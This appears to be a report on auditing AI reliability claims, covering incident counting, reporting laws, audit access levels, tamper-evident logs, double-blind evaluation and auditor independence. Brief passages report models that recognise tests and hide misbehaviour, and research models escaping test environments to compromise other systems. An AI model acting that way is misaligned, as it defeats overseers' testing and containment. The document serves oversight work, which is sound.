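Suppose that over a year customers complain about 36 serious failures of the support assistant. The provider's payment and security teams, who don't see the complaints, find 40. Twelve cases are on both lists, so customers reported 30% of the failures the teams found. If those 40 are typical, the 36 complaints are also 30% of all failures, and the estimated total is 36 / 0.30 = 120, or ten a month, as the provider claims. The two lists together contain 64 different cases, so an estimated 56 are on neither. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small, and its 95% margin is about 40 in either direction.

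The French study lists four conditions for the method, and breaking any of them can spoil the result.

- **The sources are independent.** If the teams start their searches from customers' complaints, 24 cases might be on both lists instead of 12. The estimate would fall to 60, half the true number.
- **The auditor can match the cases.** If four of the 12 shared cases look different on the two lists, the overlap appears to be eight and the estimate rises to 180.
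- **Every case has the same chance of appearing in a given source.** A data leak that no customer notices and no security tool detects will be on neither list, and the overlap gives no hint of it.
- **The population is closed.** Both lists have to cover the same conversations over the same period.

The independence assumption causes the most trouble, because official sources often share information. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, points out that when the police and labour inspectors know about a death at work, the doctor who signs the death certificate probably does too. Such links make the estimated total too low. The study cites earlier work showing that independence cannot be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources,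 because measuring the dependence between two requires a third.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the method to AI agents whose logs lose records. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in each run of the main experiment. During each run, Theodoro shut down the components that forwarded the logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of actions appeared in no log. The estimate combined the agents' own activity records, the receiving server's log, and the final state of the files and accounts the agents had worked on. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing faults on the laptop that ran the experiment. If those runs are counted as misses, the result is 269 of 300, too few to establish the 90% coverage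 that Theodoro had set as the standard.

The interval's accuracy depended almost entirely on the third source, the final state. Without it, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed records from both of the other logs. The agreement between those two logs was therefore almost no evidence that they were accurate.

In simulations, the method also failed without warning in its results. When Theodoro matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, coverage in one environment fell from about 95% to 40%. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, coverage fell to 19%, and the intervals were hardly wider than before. An auditor therefore has to judge the sources by how they work. For the support assistant, complaints and bank records are a better pair than complaints and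 angry social media posts, because the posts probably come from the same customers who complain.

### What AI incident databases contain

Public databases of AI incidents seem to offer outsiders a ready source of records. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles for editors to review. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses AI models to pick out incidents from clusters of news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the AIID had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository,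 and had 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 after removing duplicates.

Companies contribute very little to this record. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved, both before and after the event. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents themselves, and half of the incidents involved a type of risk that their filings never mentioned. McGregor, the founder of the AIID, blames legal liability in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). A frank internal account of what went wrong is useful to engineers, but it may also become evidence in a lawsuit against the company. McGregor notes that many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. An auditor who asks the provider of the support assistant for its "AI incidents" may therefore get an empty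 list even if the provider has recorded many complaints.

Records also arrive late. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date the harm started and the date of the database entry, the median delay was 117 days, and a quarter took more than 485 days. A chart of incidents by date of harm will therefore seem to show an improvement in the latest months. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how long reports usually take and scaling up recent counts accordingly. It also uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention.

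A database entry doesn't always represent one incident. The OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an article published a week after the first reports may appear as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor and the AIID for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. By contrast, the 12 matching AIID entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Most of that total came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

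Deciding which incidents are serious adds more uncertainty. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample is tiny, but the test for the support assistant also depends on judging severity. If two reviewers disagree about which of nine complaints are serious, they may also disagree about whether the provider's claim holds.

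#### Why the Agent Incident Registry doesn't rank vendors

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, is the closest match for a product like the support assistant. The team collected 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record has a supporting quotation and a label showing whether somebody suffered harm or a researcher only demonstrated that harm was possible. Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 cases, but in only 5 of the 285 that came from researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures. In 92 cases an agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm.

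Kumar and colleagues refuse to calculate failure rates or rank vendors because the registry has no data on exposure. Suppose one vendor has 20 records and 100 million conversations, and another has 5 records and 1 million conversations. The first has four times as many records, but its rate per conversation is 25 times lower. The counts also depend on who publishes. One independent research site supplied more records than any other source, and vendors with good disclosure programmes appear more often than those that don't disclose incidents. When the researchers removed the ten largest sources from their main sample, the share of cases with real harm rose from 24% to 40%.

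Capture-recapture can't use the registry's duplicates to estimate how many events nobody disclosed, because the registry's sources report on one another. The team also states that its employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people see the problem.

A public database can at most provide a minimum count of the support assistant's serious failures. Sixteen separate, confirmed serious failures from one month would refute the provider's claim, whatever the reporting rate, but two or three would not settle whether the claim is true.

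### Comparing incidents with usage

Recorded AI incidents have risen for years, but so has the use of AI. Calculating an incident rate requires a denominator, such as the number of times a system was used, and in most fields nobody collects one. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) shows that even choosing what to count is difficult. A hospital would get a different rate for the same harmful outcomes depending on whether it divided them by the number of predictions its AI system makes, decisions doctors make with its help, or patient visits in which the system was active.

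Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. Their incident index averages four series:

- incidents in the AIID that involved generative AI,
- lawsuits over generative AI,
- OpenAI's figures for content moderation and reports to a US child-protection centre, and
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports to the same centre.

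The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models processed, and business spending on models, which is given double weight. All series start at 1 in 2023, where data exist. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by over 80%.

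The researchers tested whether the fall in the ratio depended on their choice of data. With any one series left out, the ratio still fell by between 69% and 89%. It fell in 44 of the 45 combinations that left out one or two series, and missing data for 2023 partly explain the exception. The direction of the change is therefore robust to the choice of series, but every combination uses data with similar weaknesses.

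The most serious problem is that the reporting rate may have changed. Trout and colleagues suspect that the news media cover a shrinking share of AI failures as these become routine. If the reporting rate fell from 30% to 6%, the measured incident rate would drop by 80% even if the systems had not improved. The incident index also mixes harm that happened with misuse that companies prevented, and it counts copyright lawsuits, which have nothing to do with reliability. Usage figures are distorted too, because newer models process far more text for each answer. There are also only three yearly data points.

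The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller drop. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and related reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. This figure is also imperfect, because a company that invests in detection will find more violations. But it suggests that insurers shouldn't treat the 80% figure as a measured improvement in safety. A falling ratio also doesn't show that losses are shrinking, because the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe, according to the same report.

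Mengesha and colleagues made a narrower estimate, covering conversations in which US users sought support from AI systems about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimates, the number in which the system responded harmfully or failed to discourage self-harm rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. The harm figures are probably too high, because they apply results from OpenAI's tests, which used conversations it described as challenging, to every such conversation with any company's chatbot. The trend is more believable, provided OpenAI measured consistently. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a weight of 59% to use rising while harm per use fell, 10% to both rising, and 32% to the data showing no clear trend.

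### Crash records for automated vehicles

Automated cars have better incident records than any other AI product. Police, insurers and regulators were already recording crashes before these cars existed, and miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. Santoro calls automated cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist.

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. These reports give the number of crashes but not the crash rate. NHTSA warns that it doesn't adjust the counts for the number of cars or miles, so a company with a large fleet will look dangerous. Pan and colleagues show the same effect in the California disengagement data, where companies rank differently by total events than by events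 per mile. Changes in the reporting rules also affect the counts. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only notable consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, so a fall in reports after that date may come from the new rule.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers fairly requires similar crash reporting rates for both. NHTSA has estimated that the police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. A robotaxi company has to report many minor collisions that two human drivers would settle between themselves. Comparing the company's full list with police records of human drivers' crashes would make its cars look worse than they are.

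Insurance claims avoid part of this problem, because an injured person has the same reason to claim whether a person or a computer was driving. In 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to cause 26 injury claims and 78 property damage claims, while Waymo's cars had 2 and 9. Under the Poisson model, the probability of two or fewer claims when 26 are expected is about two in a billion. Unlike a low number of complaints about the support assistant, a low count here is strong evidence, because the reporting rates are similar and the exposure is known. The study is only partly independent, since Waymo employees co-wrote it, and some claims may have arrived after it ended.

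#### The dispute over Tesla's figures

For years, Tesla published the average distance between crashes for cars using its Autopilot driver-assistance system and compared it with the average for all US cars. Critics objected that drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Suppose all cars crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, and half of all miles are driven on motorways. The overall average is then one crash every 1.6 million miles. A system used only on motorways would seem 2.5 times safer than average even if it had no effect.

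The two sides of the comparison also counted different shares of their crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it found that Tesla learned of crashes through the cars' data connection mostly when an airbag or similar restraint had deployed. Only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. If a company counts only those crashes but compares its rate with the rate for all police-reported crashes, an average car will seem more than five times safer than average. Because of these two problems, the published comparison couldn't establish whether Autopilot was safe, though neither problem is evidence that it was unsafe.

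#### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

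Counting crashes would not have exposed this, because the crash was in the records and Cruise's number of crashes per mile was unaffected. An auditor would have had to compare the report's text with the car's video or a witness's account. The same applies to a support assistant whose provider reports that a data leak affected one customer when it affected 500.

### Incident-reporting duties in force

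AI in general has no equivalent of the vehicle rules. The laws that require companies to report AI incidents cover few systems. Companies must send the reports to authorities, but no one has to publish them. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duties outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Status in December 2026 |
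|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Original start date August 2026, subject to the postponement described below |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force since January 2026 |
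| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Similar events | Not yet in force; starts in January 2027 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's main rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An auditor needs to confirm which date applies to a particular system before treating an absence of incident reports as meaningful.

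The support assistant would probably fall outside all four rows, because it isn't an advanced model and customer service isn't normally a high-risk use under the EU's rules. Its overpayments would go unreported, but its data leaks might still be reported because EU data-protection law requires companies to notify a regulator within 72 hours of breaches that put people at risk, whether or not AI was involved.

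Legislators could extend these duties. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, since they already have systems for collecting reports of software vulnerabilities and companies object less to sharing security incidents. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the relevant terms and set out steps towards federal incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and discusses voluntary channels and reports of near misses as well as mandatory thresholds. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so they could give auditors usable numbers sooner, though people probably report a smaller share of them.

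More reports alone won't make the test work. Pan and colleagues call for standards that require each incident report to include how much the system was used, and Santoro finds that no current effort has solved that problem. Without waiting for a law, a business that buys the support assistant can require in its contract that the provider hand over monthly totals of conversations, complaints and disputed payments, along with the individual cases needed to measure the overlap between them.

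## Auditors' independence, access and evidence

Complaints and monthly totals can show that a provider's claim is false, but they rarely show which step of the measurement went wrong. To find out, an auditor has to recompute the score from the provider's records. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from testing. A test produces observations, whereas an auditor judges whether the evidence is good enough for the claim and states the limits of that judgement.

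### Recomputing a score

To recompute the support assistant's failure rate, the auditor first has to draw its own sample, because a provider that chooses the conversations can choose good ones. To keep either side from controlling the draw, the provider can hand over a hash of the month's complete log, and the numbers of a later public lottery can then determine which entries the auditor reads. Suppose the provider had relabelled 5,000 of its 10,000 failures as successes. A random sample of 1,100 conversations would contain five or six of them on average, and would miss them all only 0.4% of the time. The draw also has to cover the conversations that the provider left out of the score, with its reason for each exclusion.

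Next, the auditor reruns the judge with the declared prompt, thresholds and model, and with the payment records from the original run. The two totals will rarely match exactly, because borderline verdicts can change the total by about ten flags in 10,000 conversations. The auditor and the provider might therefore agree beforehand to accept a difference of 20. If the provider reported 288 flags and the rerun produces 340, the provider probably used different settings or conversations from the ones it declared.

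Sampling can't check the serious-failure rate. If the provider hid five of the month's ten serious failures, a sample of 1,100 would include one of them in about 1 audit in 180. The auditor therefore has to start from complaints and disputed payments and look up each one in the log, which requires all three sets of records to use the same conversation numbers. If a year's 36 complaints all turn up in the log with the right label, probably fewer than 8% of failures that lead to complaints are missing or mislabelled, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound. This check doesn't cover failures that nobody complains about.

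### What each level of access leaves unchecked

Researchers usually classify access by how much of the system an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read the replies. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. Grey-box access lies between the two. Owotogbe and colleagues also list "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, data and the company's own test results. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers and users typically have black-box access, trusted third-party auditors typically have grey-box access, and a company's own staff have white-box access.

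White-box access is the most thorough kind for some questions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need it because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in them. But auditing a score based on live traffic depends mainly on outside-the-box access. An auditor who had the support assistant's weights but no log could not tell how many conversations the provider had excluded.

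Evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to connect access with confidence. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Many of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or would like to, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, but they are frank about what each level would miss.

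| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal information, and interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, wider interviews | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
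| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods and cryptographic weaknesses that nobody yet knows about |

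The cost estimates are rough. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 could be achieved immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

At AAL-1, an auditor of the support assistant would try it out and read the provider's account of how it calculates the 1%. If the account left out the 20,000 customers who asked for a person, the auditor would probably not notice. At AAL-2, the auditor would reproduce a sample of the provider's measurements, which could reveal that the provider had published only flattering results, but it would still have to assume that the provider wasn't actively deceiving it.

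Even an AAL-1 audit covers much more than a single score. Checking one score takes far less work, since people can judge 1,100 conversations in about 37 hours at two minutes each, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly approves a company's best-known product without examining a riskier one. If the provider sells a second assistant to banks, a verified 1% for the first is not evidence about the second.

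A provider may also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors then draw an adverse inference unless the company has a good reason, as financial auditing standards already allow. When reporting a failure rate, the auditor could publish a second figure that counts every withheld conversation as a failure. A provider could then improve that figure by giving the auditor the withheld conversations, if few of them are failures.

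### Logs that reveal later edits

All of this assumes that the log is the one the provider wrote at the time. A provider that knows an audit is coming has a reason to tidy it. A hash chain makes such edits visible, because the hash of each entry depends on the one before:

hash of entry *k* = H(entry *k*, hash of entry *k* − 1)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If the provider later changes one word in entry 500, the hashes of that entry and every entry after it change. Deleting or inserting an entry has the same effect.

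The chain alone isn't enough, because the provider can edit entry 500 and recalculate all the later hashes in seconds. Someone else has to hold a copy of an earlier result. The full procedure is:

1. The provider adds each conversation to the chain as it ends.
2. At fixed times, it sends the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the date.
3. At the audit, the auditor recalculates the chain from the log it receives.
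4. If the result differs from a signed hash, somebody has changed the log since that date.

The provider can still rewrite any conversation recorded since its last timestamped hash, so sending hashes more often leaves it less to rewrite. The support assistant handles about 33,000 conversations a day, or 1,400 an hour. If the provider sends a hash every hour, it usually won't know which conversations it will want to hide before they are timestamped, because most customers who complain do so days or weeks later.

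The provider can still correct an entry by adding a new one that refers to it. It can also delete customers' data on request without breaking the chain, if it stores the text separately and puts only the text's hash, calculated with a random string, into the chain. The hash remains after a deletion, so the auditor can count the deleted texts and ask why they were deleted.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that the provider never logged. If the assistant pays a refund while the logging software is down, the chain links the last entry before the gap to the first one after it, and every hash is correct. In Theodoro's experiment with interrupted agent logs, 6.8% of actions appeared in no log, and hashing the surviving records would have recovered none of them. An entry that was false when the provider wrote it also passes the check, because the timestamp shows only that the entry hasn't changed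 since it was stamped.

Finding unlogged events takes records that the provider doesn't control, such as bills and payment data. Customers' own software can also supply them. If the provider hashes each logged conversation and repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, a customer can check that a conversation is in the log without seeing anyone else's. For 1,000,000 conversations, this check takes 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. If customers' software checks a random 10% of conversations and the provider leaves out all ten serious failures in a month, there is a 65% chance that somebody notices at least one missing.

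Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging for AAL-4, where it would have to cover a company's entire infrastructure. Chaining one product's log is a much smaller job and uses well-established methods, so a buyer of the support assistant could ask for it now.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Auditors also need to keep their test questions private, because a private test loses its value if the provider learns what is in it. Sending the questions through an ordinary online service reveals them to the company that runs the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation of closed models has to protect both sides' privacy. Until recently, either the evaluator had to trust the company with its questions or the company had to trust the evaluator with its model.

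On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot intended to avoid that choice (Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google's staff couldn't see the evaluators' questions or the model's answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the method, which uses the same kind of protected hardware as attestation of a served model:

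1. One side starts a protected server and pays for it. It can switch the server off but gets no other privilege.
2. Both sides check signed evidence of the software on the server.
3. The company uploads its model, and the evaluator uploads its questions. The chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, which it creates at the start and destroys at the end.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, in which the owner may black out secret parts. A program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the server.
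5. Once both sides approve, the server runs the test and releases the results to whomever they agreed on.

The fourth step is meant to keep a company's secret code from copying the questions and sending them to the company from inside the protected server, which encryption can't prevent. Restricting the code to harmless operations, such as multiplying tables of numbers, would stop this without revealing how the company combines those operations.

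The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with questions from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed before and covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not the model's safety.

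This evaluation was a clear advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, says the earlier trial used only public material. Trask and colleagues identify that material as GPT-2, an old open model, and five rows of a biology dataset.

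The evaluators still had to take several things on trust:

- **The secret code.** Gemini's software uses Google's own components, and replacing them with open ones was too much work for the project. The evaluators therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **The operating system.** Google publishes its source code and the expected hashes, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because the process uses private signing keys.
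- **The check itself.** Google's services sign and verify the evidence that the server is running the right software.
- **The chip makers.** Anyone who obtained the secret keys built into the processors could forge the evidence.

The first three all involve Google, which matters because the guarantee that protected servers offer depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user. An ordinary cloud company has little interest in a customer's test questions, but in this pilot the cloud company belonged to the same group as the developer being tested. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, and the arrangement makes accidental leaks much less likely. Evaluators who want protection against a dishonest developer would do better to use another company's cloud and to insist on the code check that the pilot couldn't complete.

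According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now limit such tests more than hardware speed does. Larger models will also need many connected chips instead of one.

Double-blind testing protects a fixed test, but it can't show how the support assistant treats real customers. The same design might help with that if the provider instead uploaded its customers' conversations, the auditor uploaded its judge, and only the failure rate left the server. The auditor would then have a failure rate for conversations that privacy rules keep it from reading, though it would still need proof that the provider had uploaded the right ones.

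### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have a reason to overlook problems if the company it audits can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

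The system already had rules to keep auditors honest. According to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*, auditors needed accreditation, couldn't sell consulting to the plants they audited, couldn't take on more than 15 audits per team in a year, and could in principle lose their licence for inaccurate work. Yet Duflo and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In 29% of cases, the auditor wrongly reported that a plant was within the limit.

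The researchers moved 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment to a different system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent agencies went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie, an organisation that funded the study. That would reduce the 29% to about 6%. The state used the new reports to enforce its pollution laws, and within six months the plants under the new system were emitting significantly less than the others. In 2015, the regulator made random assignment part of its rules (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*).

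The random design makes it very likely that the new system caused the improvement. But the researchers made the changes together, so comparing the two groups can't show how much each change contributed. A regulator that adopted central payment but skipped the repeat measurements couldn't count on the same 80%.

The support assistant is in some ways easier to audit than a factory. A factory's emissions differ from day to day, so an auditor can blame a discrepancy on the weather or the production schedule. The assistant's conversations stay the same if the provider keeps them, and a second team can judge the same 1,100 in another 37 hours. Many companies also sell such assistants, and checking conversations against a written definition doesn't take rare expertise, so random assignment of auditors could work much as it did in Gujarat.

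Auditors would find it harder to stay financially independent of the developers of the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in assessing these models for safety. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to its independence. An auditor that worked only for six leading AI companies, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each company, which is above both thresholds.

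Central payment also wouldn't stop evaluators from depending on AI companies for access. Gujarat's plants had to let auditors in, whereas AI companies mostly choose whom to admit. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their findings to keep access to future models, whoever pays them. Pollution in Gujarat fell because a regulator acted on the auditors' reports. An accurate failure rate for the support assistant will likewise change little if no customer, insurer or authority responds to it.

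The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-2 include accreditation, disclosed contracts, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on income from any one client. Gujarat had versions of some of these safeguards, and they failed. AAL-3 is the first level at which the proposal requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. The money could come from insurers, business customers, a regulator's fund or an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues didn't choose among these options, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

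### Arrangements at the end of 2026

The companies have begun to give some independent evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, now have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

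METR's staff at Anthropic have access similar in depth to that of bank examiners, but they have it because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas examiners have theirs by law. Six people is a large commitment for METR, which had an estimated 21 to 50 employees at the start of the year.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors more freedom than an agreed scope allows, so that they can widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. A delay that lasts until a large customer has renewed its contract can benefit a company as much as a deletion.

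Under a third arrangement, from the White House, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitment is part of a voluntary accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they have those standards to check against. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which is the feature of the Gujarat system that the experiment replaced.

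Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had compulsory powers to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the EU, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover the model the support assistant runs on but not the assistant's claimed failure rate. The EU's Code of Practice also requires independent evaluations, but only of companies that have signed it, and only if they can find qualified evaluators.

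A regulator also has to know that an incident has happened. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses incidents in which research models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing the incidents themselves, but points out that nobody outside could have discovered or verified them. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over such incidents.

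#### Access, evidence and confidentiality

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* was published by Brookings, a US think tank, in September 2026, after leading companies had promised to open their operations to outside evaluators. Its title states the objection to relying on that access, and the paper discusses how to make the evaluators' results useful. The objection is sound for a reliability score. Six people could spend a year inside the support assistant's provider, reading every document and talking to every engineer, but they could not confirm the 1% figure without drawing a random sample.

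The companies have real reasons for confidentiality. Anyone who steals a model's weights can use the model without its safeguards. Customers' conversations are private, export rules limit who may see some information, and an evaluator who works for several competitors might pass secrets between them. Test questions about biological weapons can also be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues accept these reasons and suggest that auditors read the most sensitive material on company premises or on monitored computers, as firms already do when they examine each other's books before a merger.

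Few of these reasons for redaction apply to the figures needed to check a score. The number of conversations, the exclusions by reason, the sample size, the judge's error rates and the date of each version reveal almost nothing about a model's weights or a customer's private life. A contract can therefore bar the company from redacting these figures while still letting it remove trade secrets and personal data. For everything else, a workable compromise is to have an outside reviewer assess the redactions. METR did this when it read the full version of one company's safety document and then stated publicly whether the deletions in the published version were reasonable.
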